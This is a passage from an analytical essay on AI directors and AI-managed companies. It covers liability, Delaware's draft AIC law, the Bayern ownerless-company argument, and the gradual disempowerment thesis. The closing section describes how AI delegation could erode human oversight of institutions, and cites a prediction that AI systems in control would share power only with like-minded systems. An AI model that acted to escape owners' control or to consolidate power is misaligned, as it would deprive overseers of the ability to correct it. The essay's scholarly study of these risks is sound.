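The proposal shows that a defendant needs legal personality and money but does not have to be human. Suppose the bakery chain's shareholders elect a provider, which approves the $80 million purchase of the rival without asking any questions. If that is gross negligence and the charter does not excuse it, the company can recover its loss from the provider without a court having to identify the employee who should have asked about the supermarket contract. Shareholders can also elect a different provider next year.

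In the University of Chicago Law School's *Replacing the Board*, Henderson insists that the firms providing board services "would be composed of human beings", which limits how far the proposal supports the case for AI directors. The people in those firms could lose clients, give evidence and feel ashamed. An AI director would need its supplier, or some other sponsor, to do these things for it.

Stevelman and Haan (2019), in *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, raise several problems that carry over to AI. Judges assess directors' care by how they deliberated, but a single entity has nobody to deliberate with. The discussion would happen inside the provider, among staff who owe their duties to their employer, not the client. Some liability also depends on what directors knew. A director who approves a misleading public statement is worse off legally if she knew it was misleading,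 and it is unclear how this would apply to a board with no people on it.

One of their objections, that a provider cannot decide impartially whether the company should sue the provider, looks more like an advantage, because the provider would struggle to block a derivative suit. If one entity made up the whole board, whether a professional firm or a company built around an AI system, the obstacle that the pension funds in the Boeing case had to overcome before they could sue would nearly disappear.

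Loyalty is harder to police. *Upstream Liability, Entities as Boards, and the Theory of the Firm* (2019) asks how a court should treat a managing entity that uses its own accounting or banking department for the company it manages. Courts usually judge a conflict of interest by examining a contract, but in this case there may not be one. A similar question would arise whenever an AI director favoured its supplier's cloud storage or compliance software.

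### The arguments for an AI vote

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) proposes that the law keep human directors as the default but allow companies to elect AI systems or firms as well. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can help in ways that humans cannot, that the usual reasons for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that this requirement fits poorly with American business law, which mostly leaves investors free to make their own arrangements.

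An AI system could help a board partly by reading all the papers, which a part-time director may not finish. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. Being better than one director is a low standard, and chief executives have their own reasons for thinking poorly of the people who supervise them. An AI system could also read the papers as an adviser, without a vote on the board.

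Independence is a better reason for giving AI systems a vote, because advice alone will not get a director to oppose a chief executive she is afraid to challenge. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, starts from the long failure to find truly independent directors and proposes assigning fiduciary duties to AI systems. Resnick, in *The Independence Illusion*, argues that directors rarely get a seat without management's prior approval, so those who do tend to get on with managers. Disclosure rules cannot solve this, since they cover payments and family ties but mostly miss friendship.

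Resnick's main example is a board led by Jack Dorsey, which approved paying $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service that belonged to his friend Jay-Z. A Delaware court dismissed the shareholders' suit while conceding that the deal was, "by all accounts, a terrible business decision". Delaware judges have treated other relationships as disqualifying, including joint ownership of an aeroplane and a fifty-year friendship that also involved money. Resnick concludes that judges decide by impression which relationships disqualify. An AI system has no friends and no career, so this problem would not arise.

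Designers can build their own biases into an AI system, but Resnick replies that people can test and correct software, whereas they "cannot patch a friendship." Being able to test the system is a real advantage. An auditor could show an AI director the same purchase twice, once with a stranger as the seller and once with the chief executive's friend, and see whether the vote changed, which nobody can do with a human director.

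But Resnick's point about selection also applies to software. If managers choose the system, they will probably prefer one that has not embarrassed other managers, and a supplier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to sell them one. Such a supplier could affect hundreds of boards, whereas a human director who depends on the chief executive's goodwill affects a few at most. An AI director would therefore be more independent than a human only if shareholders or an outside body chose it and ran the tests.

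### Six human boards and one AI board

The best-known evidence on capability comes from researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. They gave six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots the same agenda for a two-hour meeting and kept transcripts (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). The AI board was a group of software agents that followed ordinary board procedure and kept track of the discussion in a structured memory.

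Independent human experts and AI assessors scored every board on eight criteria: decision quality, practicality of the decisions, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them. The assessors criticised the human boards for discussing their options without settling on a strategy and for making little use of the papers they had received. The AI board cited figures from the documents, sorted out discrepancies between them during the meeting and attached next steps to its decisions. It did worse on the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust.

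This is good evidence that AI can run an orderly meeting about a written case. It is weaker evidence that AI would govern a company well:

- There was only one AI board, so the experiment cannot show how much another run, or another model, would have differed.
- The scores measure how the boards discussed and planned. Nobody could check whether the AI board's strategy would have made more money, because the case ended with the meeting.
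- Assessors could probably recognise the AI board from its tidy transcript, and the AI assessors may have favoured a style like their own.
- Everyone worked from papers that the researchers had supplied. A real board also has to suspect that its papers leave something out, which is what went wrong in the cases of the bakery's ovens and peanut test.

The experiment also tested an all-AI board, while Kelley proposes a mixed one. The human executives might have done better with one AI colleague, or they might have stopped reading the board papers altogether. The researchers recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and find blind spots, and do not expect them to replace human boards.

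Doubts about AI's ability are nevertheless a weak basis for the natural-person rule. The law firm Torys argued in *(Circuit)Board Strategy* (2025) that AI could not yet make the nuanced judgement calls that boards need. Even if that was right, a newer model could overcome the objection. Other objections would still apply to a system that made better decisions than any human director. They concern what people want from liability after a decision goes wrong, which is to deter future offenders, compensate those who lost, and have a public body condemn what happened.

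### Deterring a director with nothing to lose

A human director may refuse to approve a friend's bad deal because she could lose money, other board seats or her reputation. An AI system has none of these to lose. *Boards-R-Us* estimates that a director's reputation could be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year or more, a sum many directors would not want to risk.

Supporters of AI directors can reply that the system has no friends to favour and no use for a bribe, so it needs less deterring. Its supplier and the managers who configure it do have motives to misuse it, but a law could deter them by requiring every AI director to have a sponsor, a company that publicly backs the system and pays for its breaches of duty. The deterrents for human directors are already fairly weak. Insurers paid the whole Boeing settlement, and exculpation clauses shield directors from damages for most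 carelessness. Concern for reputation doesn't reliably prevent failures of oversight either. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal even though its board included a former dean of Stanford's business school and three chief executives of other companies.

Sponsorship could also fail in a less obvious way, because Delaware directors mostly have to pay only for disloyalty or bad faith, and both usually depend on what a person knew and intended. Suppose an all-AI board at the bakery ignored an audit that found the safety monitor unreliable. In a human board, that could well count as bad faith. But if a court cannot find that software consciously ignores anything, there is no breach, and a sponsor who promised to pay for breaches owes nothing. The Bar and Bench article raises the same concern about Indian criminal law, which attributes to a company the guilty mind of the people who direct it,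 and argues that making an AI system a director would create a "vacuum".

A legislature could fix this by replacing the intent requirement with a test of whether a reasonable director with the same information would have acted. Petrin favours such an objective standard for companies. It would give sponsors a strong reason to test their systems, but it would also make them liable for mistakes for which human directors are not liable. Some sponsors would charge heavily for the risk and others would stay out of the market. The standard would deter only sponsors, and would have little effect on the managers who chose the system and gave it documents unless the law covered them separately.

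### Money for the people who lost it

An AI system owns nothing a court could take, but of the things it lacks, money is the easiest for others to supply. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, proposes minimum capital as a condition for AI managers of firms with limited liability, and a law on AI directors could set the same condition. If the sponsor had to post $20 million for the system's seat on the bakery's board and insure the rest, the bakery could recover all of the $32 million it overpaid for its rival. Few outside directors could pay that from their savings. An insurer would also raise the premium for a system with a bad record, which would add a little deterrence.

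The company would presumably pay for the capital and the insurance through the sponsor's fee, so shareholders would in effect be buying their own compensation in advance. They already do much the same when a company insures its directors. If compensation were the only aim, a well-funded AI director could be better than a human one. But the funding does not provide condemnation, and a sponsor can treat a predictable payout as a cost of business.

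### Who can change the director's mind

A chief executive who wants to remove an uncooperative director normally has to persuade the shareholders, and the result is public. Whoever controls an AI director could retrain it overnight, and the company would still list the same director. Even a well-meant update by the supplier could change how the director votes on redundancies or debt without a shareholder vote.

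Shareholders could instead elect a fixed version of the model and approve any replacement, just as they elect a new human director. An independent custodian could hold the software and record every change to it. Those records would help deter tampering, because a manager who altered the settings could leave a dated entry with her name on it.

Even when the version is fixed, the director's vote still depends on the instructions it receives and the documents it reads, and managers will write most of those documents. Because the model doesn't change, managers could also obtain the same version and keep revising a proposal until their copy votes for it. This would be a stronger form of the rehearsal that CoreMate allows at Kirin. A court would have trouble calling it tampering, because preparing a persuasive paper is part of a manager's job. The custodian could perhaps keep the exact version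 secret, but then shareholders would know less about the director they had elected.

### One model on many boards

Stevelman and Haan worry that the expense of entering the business would leave only a few providers serving many public companies. The market for AI directors could be even more concentrated. Using the same model on two boards resembles having one person sit on both, though software can attend any number of meetings.

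This undermines the capital and insurance that otherwise solve the compensation problem. Suppose one model sits on 200 boards and has a 1% chance each year, on each board, of approving a purchase that loses $32 million. The average loss is 200 × 0.01 × $32 million, or $64 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, more than 99 years in 100 will have six or fewer, so a sponsor with $192 million, enough to cover six, can nearly always pay in full. If the mistakes instead come from one flaw that affects every board in the same year, the average loss is unchanged, but the sponsor will typically owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $6.4 billion in the other, of which its $192 million covers 3%.

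Real errors would fall between these extremes, since the 200 companies would face different decisions. Valery Yakubovich, who led the Wharton side of the board experiment, told Stern that a single AI mistake can escalate exponentially, and he asks where in the process people should be placed to catch it.

Shared errors also make fault harder to see. Judges and shareholders often assess directors by comparing them with others in the same position. If every bakery chain has the same model on its board and the chains all overpay when they buy rivals, each purchase looks normal for the industry and nobody seems to blame.

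A regulator could limit how many board seats one model holds. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, already restricts the same director from serving competing companies. Stevelman and Haan expect this rule to keep board service providers out of the industries they know best. A judge would have to decide whether two copies of a model count as the same director. Separate copies need not share memories, so one company's secrets would not automatically reach a competitor. However, two copies might still choose the same prices without communicating. A limit on seats would reduce the largest losses, but probably by less than the number of different models suggests, because suppliers train their models on much of the same text.

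### Questioning a machine

After a disaster, a court can put a director under oath, ask why she voted as she did, and punish her for lying. An AI system can also explain its vote, but it writes the explanation afterwards, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the vote.

The best reply is that a court would not have to rely on the answer. With the fixed model, the documents and a log of the meeting, an expert could repeat the vote a hundred times with one paper removed or one fact added. If the system approves the rival bakery in 97 runs out of 100 with the original papers, but in only 4 once the end date of the supermarket contract is added, the court has learned that the missing date mattered. Human directors forget, revise their memories and, as Resnick notes, have biases that they cannot put into words. Rerunning an AI director's vote could well give better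 evidence of why a decision came out as it did than a human director's testimony.

Companies may not want to keep such good evidence. Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence told Stern that boards worry about AI recording every remark in a form that investors could later obtain in a lawsuit. The law would therefore have to require the logs, and ideally put them outside the company's control.

Even with complete logs, the public would have nobody to condemn when an AI director failed. The ruling against Centro's outside directors condemned particular people, but the same ruling against an AI director would embarrass only its sponsor. Stevelman and Haan argue that directors answer for a company's choices through conscience as well as law. They mention the early colonial trading companies, whose directors heard complaints from local communities and settled disputes. People with a grievance want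 to be heard by someone who could have acted differently, and Eng and Yam found that punishing a machine gives them less of a sense of justice. The sponsor's chief executive could apologise or resign. But if she had never heard of the bakery before the peanut case, she would be taking the blame for a decision she did not make, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Whether to repeal the rule

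Daeenabi's appeal to free choice is persuasive for people who get to choose. Shareholders who knowingly elect an AI director can accept weaker deterrence in return for better decisions, and investors who dislike the idea can buy other shares. But the customer with the peanut allergy never agreed to an AI director. Partly for that reason, Rhee, who finds the idea of AI managers compelling, argued in 2024 for keeping them out of corporations, whose size lets them do more harm to outsiders. Rhee would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, with federal registration and rules for removing them.

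In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) adds that nobody should let an AI system run a firm unless it can be subject to duty and accountability. Owners would write its duties into a contract, approve certain decisions and keep the power to remove it. They could also be liable to outsiders, which gives them a reason to monitor it. This arrangement addresses deterrence better than a sponsor alone does, but it suits a firm with, say, five owners. A public company's thousands of shareholders, many of whom vote through an asset manager's software, could hardly monitor a director that closely.

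The Bar and Bench article argues for keeping the rule and giving AI a formal place as a non-voting observer, with a named human director accountable for what the AI is there to do. For a mixed board, this seems the better option. A single AI vote would seldom change a result, judging by the arithmetic of SKAI's board, so the company would lose little by withholding it, and a person would still answer for every decision. An all-AI board could offer much larger gains, particularly in independence, but the problems of intent, condemnation and shared errors are also greatest there. One simulated meeting is not enough evidence to justify those risks. A much better test would be to have AI boards make binding decisions for small private firms over several years, with sponsors liable under an objective standard.

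## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

Delaware officials have drafted a law to test AI managers in privately owned firms. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which would have one owner and an AI agent running the business. The owner would put up capital in advance and would mostly not be liable for harm exceeding that amount.

The plan began with a 2025 resolution of the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Delaware News presented the resolution as a way to test AI agents in corporate governance. According to the *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025), one of the commission's subcommittees worked on the rules while the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, formed her own group to investigate a structure. This work resulted in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware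 Code* (2026), dated 2 June. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, expects the legislature to consider it in 2027. The draft will need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

### One owner and an AI manager

The owner, whom the draft calls the member, appoints an AI agent as manager. The agent must be software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The AIC can own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. The natural-person rule does not bar an AI manager, because it applies to the directors of corporations and an AIC has no directors.

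An AIC's public founding document states its purpose, which can be any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the company lawyer who was the draft law's main drafter, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could, but did not believe a company would do that. If an AIC loses its agent, the owner must appoint another within 30 days and run the business until then.

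At first, companies managed by an AI agent could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which Delaware exempts participants from some of its rules. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and each test within it could last up to 24 months. Applicants would have to describe the risks to outsiders, show that they could shut the agent down, and list the rules from which they wanted exemptions. The agency in charge of a rule could refuse to exempt them from it, and criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply.

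An AIC in the trial could trade only with organisations. This would exclude shops that sell to individuals, such as Andon Market in San Francisco, where Quinn describes an AI agent called Luna setting prices and hiring staff. An AIC's owner would also have to be a Delaware company or similar body, which usually has limited liability itself. A victim trying to reach the people who ultimately profit would therefore have to get past both the AIC and its owner.

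### What the agent did, knew and intended

Section 81-301 requires the agent to document every action in a signed record, which can be signed electronically. The owner must also document its own actions. During the trial, the owner must keep all records from the ordinary course of business, including any information the agent receives or produces, which makes for a more complete record than most human managers leave.

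The draft does not require the agent to record its reasons, though an expert might be able to infer them from the inputs. The owner can see all the records and the state can demand them, but a victim has no right to them before suing, and any records the state obtains are exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The owner must keep the records for only two years after leaving the trial, but some claims against a dissolved AIC can begin up to three years after it publishes notice of its closure, so the owner may have lawfully deleted the evidence by the time a victim sues.

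Section 81-103 deals with the difficulty of proving that software knew or intended anything. Suppose the bakery chain, a Delaware corporation, sets up an AIC to trade in flour. The agent buys a cheap consignment that contains almond, as disclosed on page 40 of the paperwork, and sells it to a biscuit maker as pure wheat flour.

A court would presume that the AIC knew about the almond, because the agent possessed the paperwork. It would also presume that the agent intended the sale and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen, such as a product recall. The biscuit maker would not have to prove what happened inside the model. This closes much of the responsibility gap for the company itself, much as Petrin's proposed direct duty on companies would.

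The presumption about knowledge may go too far, because it also covers facts that the agent "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. A capable model could derive an enormous number of facts that nobody has asked it about. A court might limit the presumption to facts relevant to the task. The draft also does not explain how an AIC could rebut the presumption.

Neither presumption applies to the owner. The bakery chain could therefore truthfully say that it did not know about the almond, even though the law would treat the company it owns as having known.

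### Capital in place of personal liability

The owner of an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) does not have to pay the company's debts merely because it owns the company. To collect from the owner, a creditor can ask a court to "pierce the veil" on the grounds that the company was a mere instrument of the owner, or argue that the company acted as the owner's agent. Delaware courts seldom pierce the veil, but the possibility gives owners a reason to treat the company as a real business.

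Section 81-303 blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the harmful act. To qualify, it must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and it must have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft contains no figure.

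Even if the AIC has enough capital, the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. "Wilful" includes violations that the owner should have known about. The owner is also liable if it let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose and knew or should have known this. If the flour trader began selling medicines and the bakery never read its reports, the bakery could not plead ignorance. In this respect, an AIC's owner would face a stricter test than Boeing's directors did, because shareholders had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

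The owner also remains responsible for its own conduct. If the bakery, as owner, carelessly configured the agent to ignore everything after page 10 of a document, the biscuit maker could sue the bakery for negligence. The owner may change the agent's training without amending the company's operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the agent stays correct. The owner would have to sign a record of the change, and that record might become the best evidence against it.

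A company's capital limits both the compensation victims can receive and the loss that deters its owners. Suppose a safety check costs $30,000 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss. The check is worth making because it prevents an average loss of $50,000 a year. But it saves an owner with only $1 million at stake an average of $10,000 a year, so that owner will be tempted to skip it. The owner may also withdraw profits as long as the AIC stays adequately capitalised, so even a business that earns $3 million a year need not build up more money to pay claims.

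Ordinary subsidiaries create the same temptation, but an AIC's owner has somewhat more reason to be careful because the state can remove it from the trial.

### A $5 million loss

Suppose the flour trader has $1 million in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the trader's minimum capital at $500,000. The biscuit maker has to recall its products because of the almond, and the recall costs it $5 million. It sues in the Court of Chancery, the only court where the draft lets an AIC's trading partners bring such a dispute.

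The AIC is liable for the full amount but can pay only $1 million, or 20% of the loss. That amount could shrink, because the AIC may advance the owner's legal costs if somebody sues the owner as well. If the bakery spends $200,000 of the AIC's money defending itself and does not have to repay it, the biscuit maker is left with $800,000.

To collect more, the biscuit maker could argue that the AIC was never adequately capitalised. The AIC passes the numerical tests, since $1 million is more than the $500,000 minimum. But it must also have had enough capital for its business, and a judge might decide that $1 million is too little for a company that sells food ingredients, given what recalls cost. Even then, the biscuit maker would still have to prove that the AIC was the bakery's instrument or agent.

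The test applies at the time of each act, so the result can change if the harm comes in stages. Suppose the agent sold the almond flour in ten consignments, each causing $500,000 of harm. After the first sale, the AIC owes $500,000. To pass the test, its assets must now exceed that debt plus the $500,000 minimum, or $1 million, and they no longer do. If a court counts the debt from the moment of sale, the AIC was undercapitalised for the other nine sales, and the bakery loses its automatic defence for $4.5 million of the harm.

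The biscuit maker has another argument, which could let it recover the full amount. Section 81-402 requires the owner to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this. Once the AIC owes $5 million, its assets must exceed $5.5 million, so the bakery would have to pay in more than $4.5 million. The AIC could then pay the biscuit maker in full. If this duty is read literally, it cancels most of the protection the owner is supposed to get by capitalizing the AIC.

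The bakery would reply that section 81-303 frees an owner from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It could also dissolve the AIC and rely on a clause that limits an owner's liability for later claims to what the dissolved company paid out to that owner. The bakery's reading is probably closer to what the drafters wanted, since Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC to any other limited liability company. But the biscuit maker's reading gives the creditor's right in section 81-403 an obvious use. The legislature could settle this by stating whether the top-up duty covers losses that have already happened.

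What the biscuit maker would have recovered without the new law depends on how the bakery would have used the agent.

| How the bakery uses the agent | Available without suing the bakery as owner | Possible routes to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Through an AIC with adequate capital | $1 million | The top-up duty; the bakery's own negligence; fraud, wilful violation or business outside the stated purpose |
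| Through an AIC without adequate capital | $1 million | The same routes, and a claim that the AIC was the bakery's instrument or agent |
| Through an ordinary subsidiary with $1 million | $1 million | The bakery's own negligence or fraud; a claim that the subsidiary was its instrument or agent |
| In its own business | $5 million, if the bakery can pay | None needed |

Compared with the rules for an ordinary subsidiary, the draft takes away claims that seldom succeed and might give victims a powerful new one. Victims would lose most if companies moved AI agents out of their own businesses and into AICs. *AI and Liability* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, they warn, companies would have a reason to replace human workers with software just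 to escape liability for mistakes. An AIC would let companies escape some of that liability, provided they put in adequate capital.

Unlike the biscuit maker, a person with a nut allergy who ate one of the biscuits would never have traded with the AIC, so the AIC would not have had to tell her that it was part of a trial. She also would not have agreed to sue in the Court of Chancery, but she would have to share the same $1 million with everyone else.

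### A duty that only the owner can enforce

Under section 81-405, the owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Section 81-702 allows only the owner to sue in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights, so the owner also decides whether to enforce those duties against itself.

Suppose the bakery sells its AIC $150,000 worth of old flour for $300,000. This is disloyal, and the AIC has a claim against the bakery for the $150,000 it overpaid. While the AIC can pay its debts, the claim hardly matters, because the bakery has only moved its own money from one company to another. After the almond recall, however, that $150,000 would have gone to the biscuit maker, and the bakery has no reason to sue itself for it.

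A large corporation's shareholders can bring a derivative suit in this situation, as the pension funds did at Boeing, but an AIC has no other shareholders to bring one. Creditors can sue on behalf of a Delaware corporation that cannot pay its debts, but not on behalf of an ordinary LLC, and the draft follows the LLC rule. Even if the agent's records clearly showed the inflated price, nobody outside the company would have the right to use them for this claim.

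Besides enforcing the top-up duty, creditors can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is undercapitalised or acting unlawfully, and the court can appoint a receiver to wind it up. The draft allows a dissolved AIC to pursue lawsuits, so a receiver might try to sue the bakery, though the bakery would object that section 81-702 reserves such suits for the owner. A clause giving receivers the power to bring these suits, or giving it to creditors once the AIC cannot pay, would remove that obstacle with little burden on honest owners.

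Section 81-702 also seems to conflict with what supporters want the agent to do. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits. As the section stands, the flour trader's agent could not even sue a customer over an unpaid invoice, and the owner would have to bring the case.

### Whether AI can already run a company

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that existing American company law could already leave software in control of a company. LLC statutes let owners write almost any internal rules they like into an operating agreement, and Bayern used this freedom in four steps:

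1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only owner.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person gives up ownership, and the agreement provides that the company continues without any owner.

The software would still not be a legal person, but the company is one and could hold a bank account, hire people and sue them. Nobody would be left to overrule the software that decides what the company does.

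The fourth step is the weakest. LLC statutes commonly require a company to dissolve after a set period without an owner, such as 90 days. Bayern thought some of these statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about regulating AI, replied that this misreads the statutes, because the legislators who wrote them assumed that a company has owners. Scherer's reading seems closer to what legislators intended, but a court that takes the wording literally might side with Bayern.

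Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed that software could control a company but thought this was dangerous. Such companies would suit criminals, because a court could not imprison anyone for what the companies did. LoPucki also doubted that states would close the loophole, since they compete for the fees that companies pay.

In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay, who runs the AI compliance firm Norm Ai, argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) now use this point to support the AIC in their *Fortune* article, "Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents".

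An LLC's owner has a simpler option that does not depend on the dispute over ownerless companies. She can keep the company, let software make every business decision and never intervene. A person may have to sign some documents, but the software still has real authority. The owner could still face claims that the company was her instrument or agent. The draft would give her a formal AI manager and better protection from those claims.

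The draft rules out Bayern's ownerless company, because an AIC must dissolve when it has no owner. It also prevents two AICs from owning each other, because it forbids one AIC from owning another. But it does not expressly forbid an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns the AIC, which would leave both companies without a human owner. The officials who admit applicants to the trial could refuse such an arrangement, but an express ban in the law would be safer.

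### The supporters' case

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think a ban on AI-run companies would fail. They expect these companies to move abroad, or onto anonymous computer networks that courts cannot reach, if the United States offers them no accountable legal form. They argue that a legal form gives victims an identifiable defendant, a log of what the agent did, and capital from which to collect damages.

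The log is the strongest part of this case, because few existing companies have to keep anything like it. The capital also helps, since an ordinary LLC can start with almost nothing. The argument about a defendant is weaker, because applicants for the supervised trial would be Delaware companies with names and addresses, and a victim could already try to sue them for what their agents do. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told its June meeting that no clear party is accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong. That may be true of anonymous software, but people who want to stay anonymous will not apply.

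Supporters could reply that it is hard to find the right defendant when many agents from different suppliers take part in one deal. An AIC must give its trading partners its owner's contact details and a registration number before dealing with them. Arbel (2026) and co-authors make a related case for the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which ties each system's actions to a human owner. They also predict that the AI systems in control would share power only with systems that have the same goals, because the company owns the resources they need. Over time, each company would act like a single agent with something to lose, so the threat of damages would influence it directly.

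That prediction does not fit Delaware's draft very well. An AIC's agent works towards goals set in advance, and the owner can retrain or replace it at any time. Damages would have to deter the owner, but the owner may have only $1 million at stake.

### The critics' case

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the draft's protection for owners looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The lawyer John Jenkins also objects, asking why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

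Ann Lipton, a professor of business law, by contrast questions whether the AIC would protect owners as much as its drafters intend, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities*. The draft law gives several reasons for this doubt. The duty to top up capital could make the owner pay for everything, and an owner cannot be sure in advance how much capital a judge will consider enough for its business. Courts in other states might also hesitate to apply Delaware's rules on a new kind of company when one of their own residents has been hurt.

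Both sides could be right, because an owner might escape liability in one case and bear all of it in another. This uncertainty also makes the risk hard to insure. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as an entirely new challenge for the insurers who cover directors and officers, because no human is in control. The draft allows but does not require an AIC to insure itself. The trial's supervisors could make insurance a condition of entry, and a $5 million policy would have paid most or all of the biscuit maker's claim.

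Other criticism concerns who is promoting the scheme. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the trial, made the public case for it with Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which is helping to build it. Both disclosed their positions, and their article states that Norm Ai leads the partnership with the state. Governments often need technical help from industry, but Norm Ai sells compliance software and could profit if AICs spread, and Patibanda-Sanchez has welcomed the fees that a new type of company would bring. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue.

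The draft would also give the Secretary of State a lot of power. She would chair the committee that admits applicants, administer the trial and set the minimum capital on which owners' protection partly depends. She, her two appointees and the governor's four appointees would hold seven of the committee's ten votes, one more than it needs for a decision. No one could appeal its decisions to admit or refuse applicants. The attorney general and the chief justice would also have votes, but they could not block anything on their own. The chief justice might later have to recuse himself if an AIC's case reached his court.

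Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise that the trial will give legislators a full record to decide what to do next. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but the law expires 36 months after enactment. If the trial starts as late as the draft allows and the last test runs its full length, the report could arrive up to six months after the law has lapsed. In that case, legislators would have only interim reports to help them decide whether to extend the law, and the committee may choose not to publish those.

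On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry's role in the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer warned his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting states' AI initiatives. Delaware's legislators could address part of the concern by writing the minimum capital into the law, which would make them defend the figure in public.

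## The gradual disempowerment argument applied to companies

Under Delaware's draft law, every company with an AI manager would still have an owner who could replace that manager. This power may give owners little control if AI does most of the work across the economy and owners can no longer judge the results. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over companies, governments and culture through many small decisions to rely on AI, without any AI system trying to seize power.

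### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Some human influence over a company is deliberate. The bakery chain's shareholders elect directors, and its customers can buy bread elsewhere. Other influence comes from the chain's dependence on human work and judgement. Bakers can leave if conditions get bad, and an accountant can refuse to count next year's sales as this year's. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody designed it as a safeguard and large companies have never operated without it.

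AI could remove companies' need for human staff. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that software doing an accountant's job would refuse dishonest instructions less often than a person would. Staff who lose their wages also lose much of their influence as customers.

Competition then pushes companies to delegate even if their managers have doubts. Suppose two bakery chains start with equal sales. The first lets AI agents set prices and buy flour around the clock, and grows by 10% a year. The second has managers approve these decisions and grows by 7%. After 20 years, the second chain's sales have almost quadrupled, but its share of the two chains' combined sales has fallen from 50% to 37%. After 50 years, its share is 20%.

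Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, because people stay well off while they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet even their basic needs. The two bakeries illustrate only the relative kind. Absolute disempowerment would require something more, such as automated companies outbidding people for land and energy.

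The first serious competitors to human workers will probably be people working with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that these teams could outcompete people working without AI even if their output reflected human values less well. A company could then drift from what its people want even though a manager was still named as the decision-maker every time.

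Competition should affect boards less than it affects managers. It rewards speed in pricing and purchasing, where an hour's delay can cost money. A board meets a few times a year to choose a chief executive or approve the accounts, so cutting out the directors would save little time. They would probably keep their seats, but they would supervise operations too fast and complicated for them to follow.

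The next step in the argument is that delegation is hard to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in governments. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, so they delegate more. People get out of practice and eventually cannot judge the system well enough to challenge it. The same might happen to the bakery if it stopped employing flour buyers. It could hire some back while other companies still trained them, but not once the whole industry had automated the job.

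*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. One company with a bad AI manager falls far short of that. Kulveit and colleagues reach their conclusion about humanity as a whole by adding that institutions affect one another. For example, companies can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, which let them automate further.

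The claim about need is the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and often serve them badly. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the need for taxpayers that may have helped create them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before AI could do some management jobs, companies would still need people for them. That would limit disempowerment, but it would do little to protect directors from it, since AI can already write the board papers they rely on.

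### Two earlier stories about automated companies

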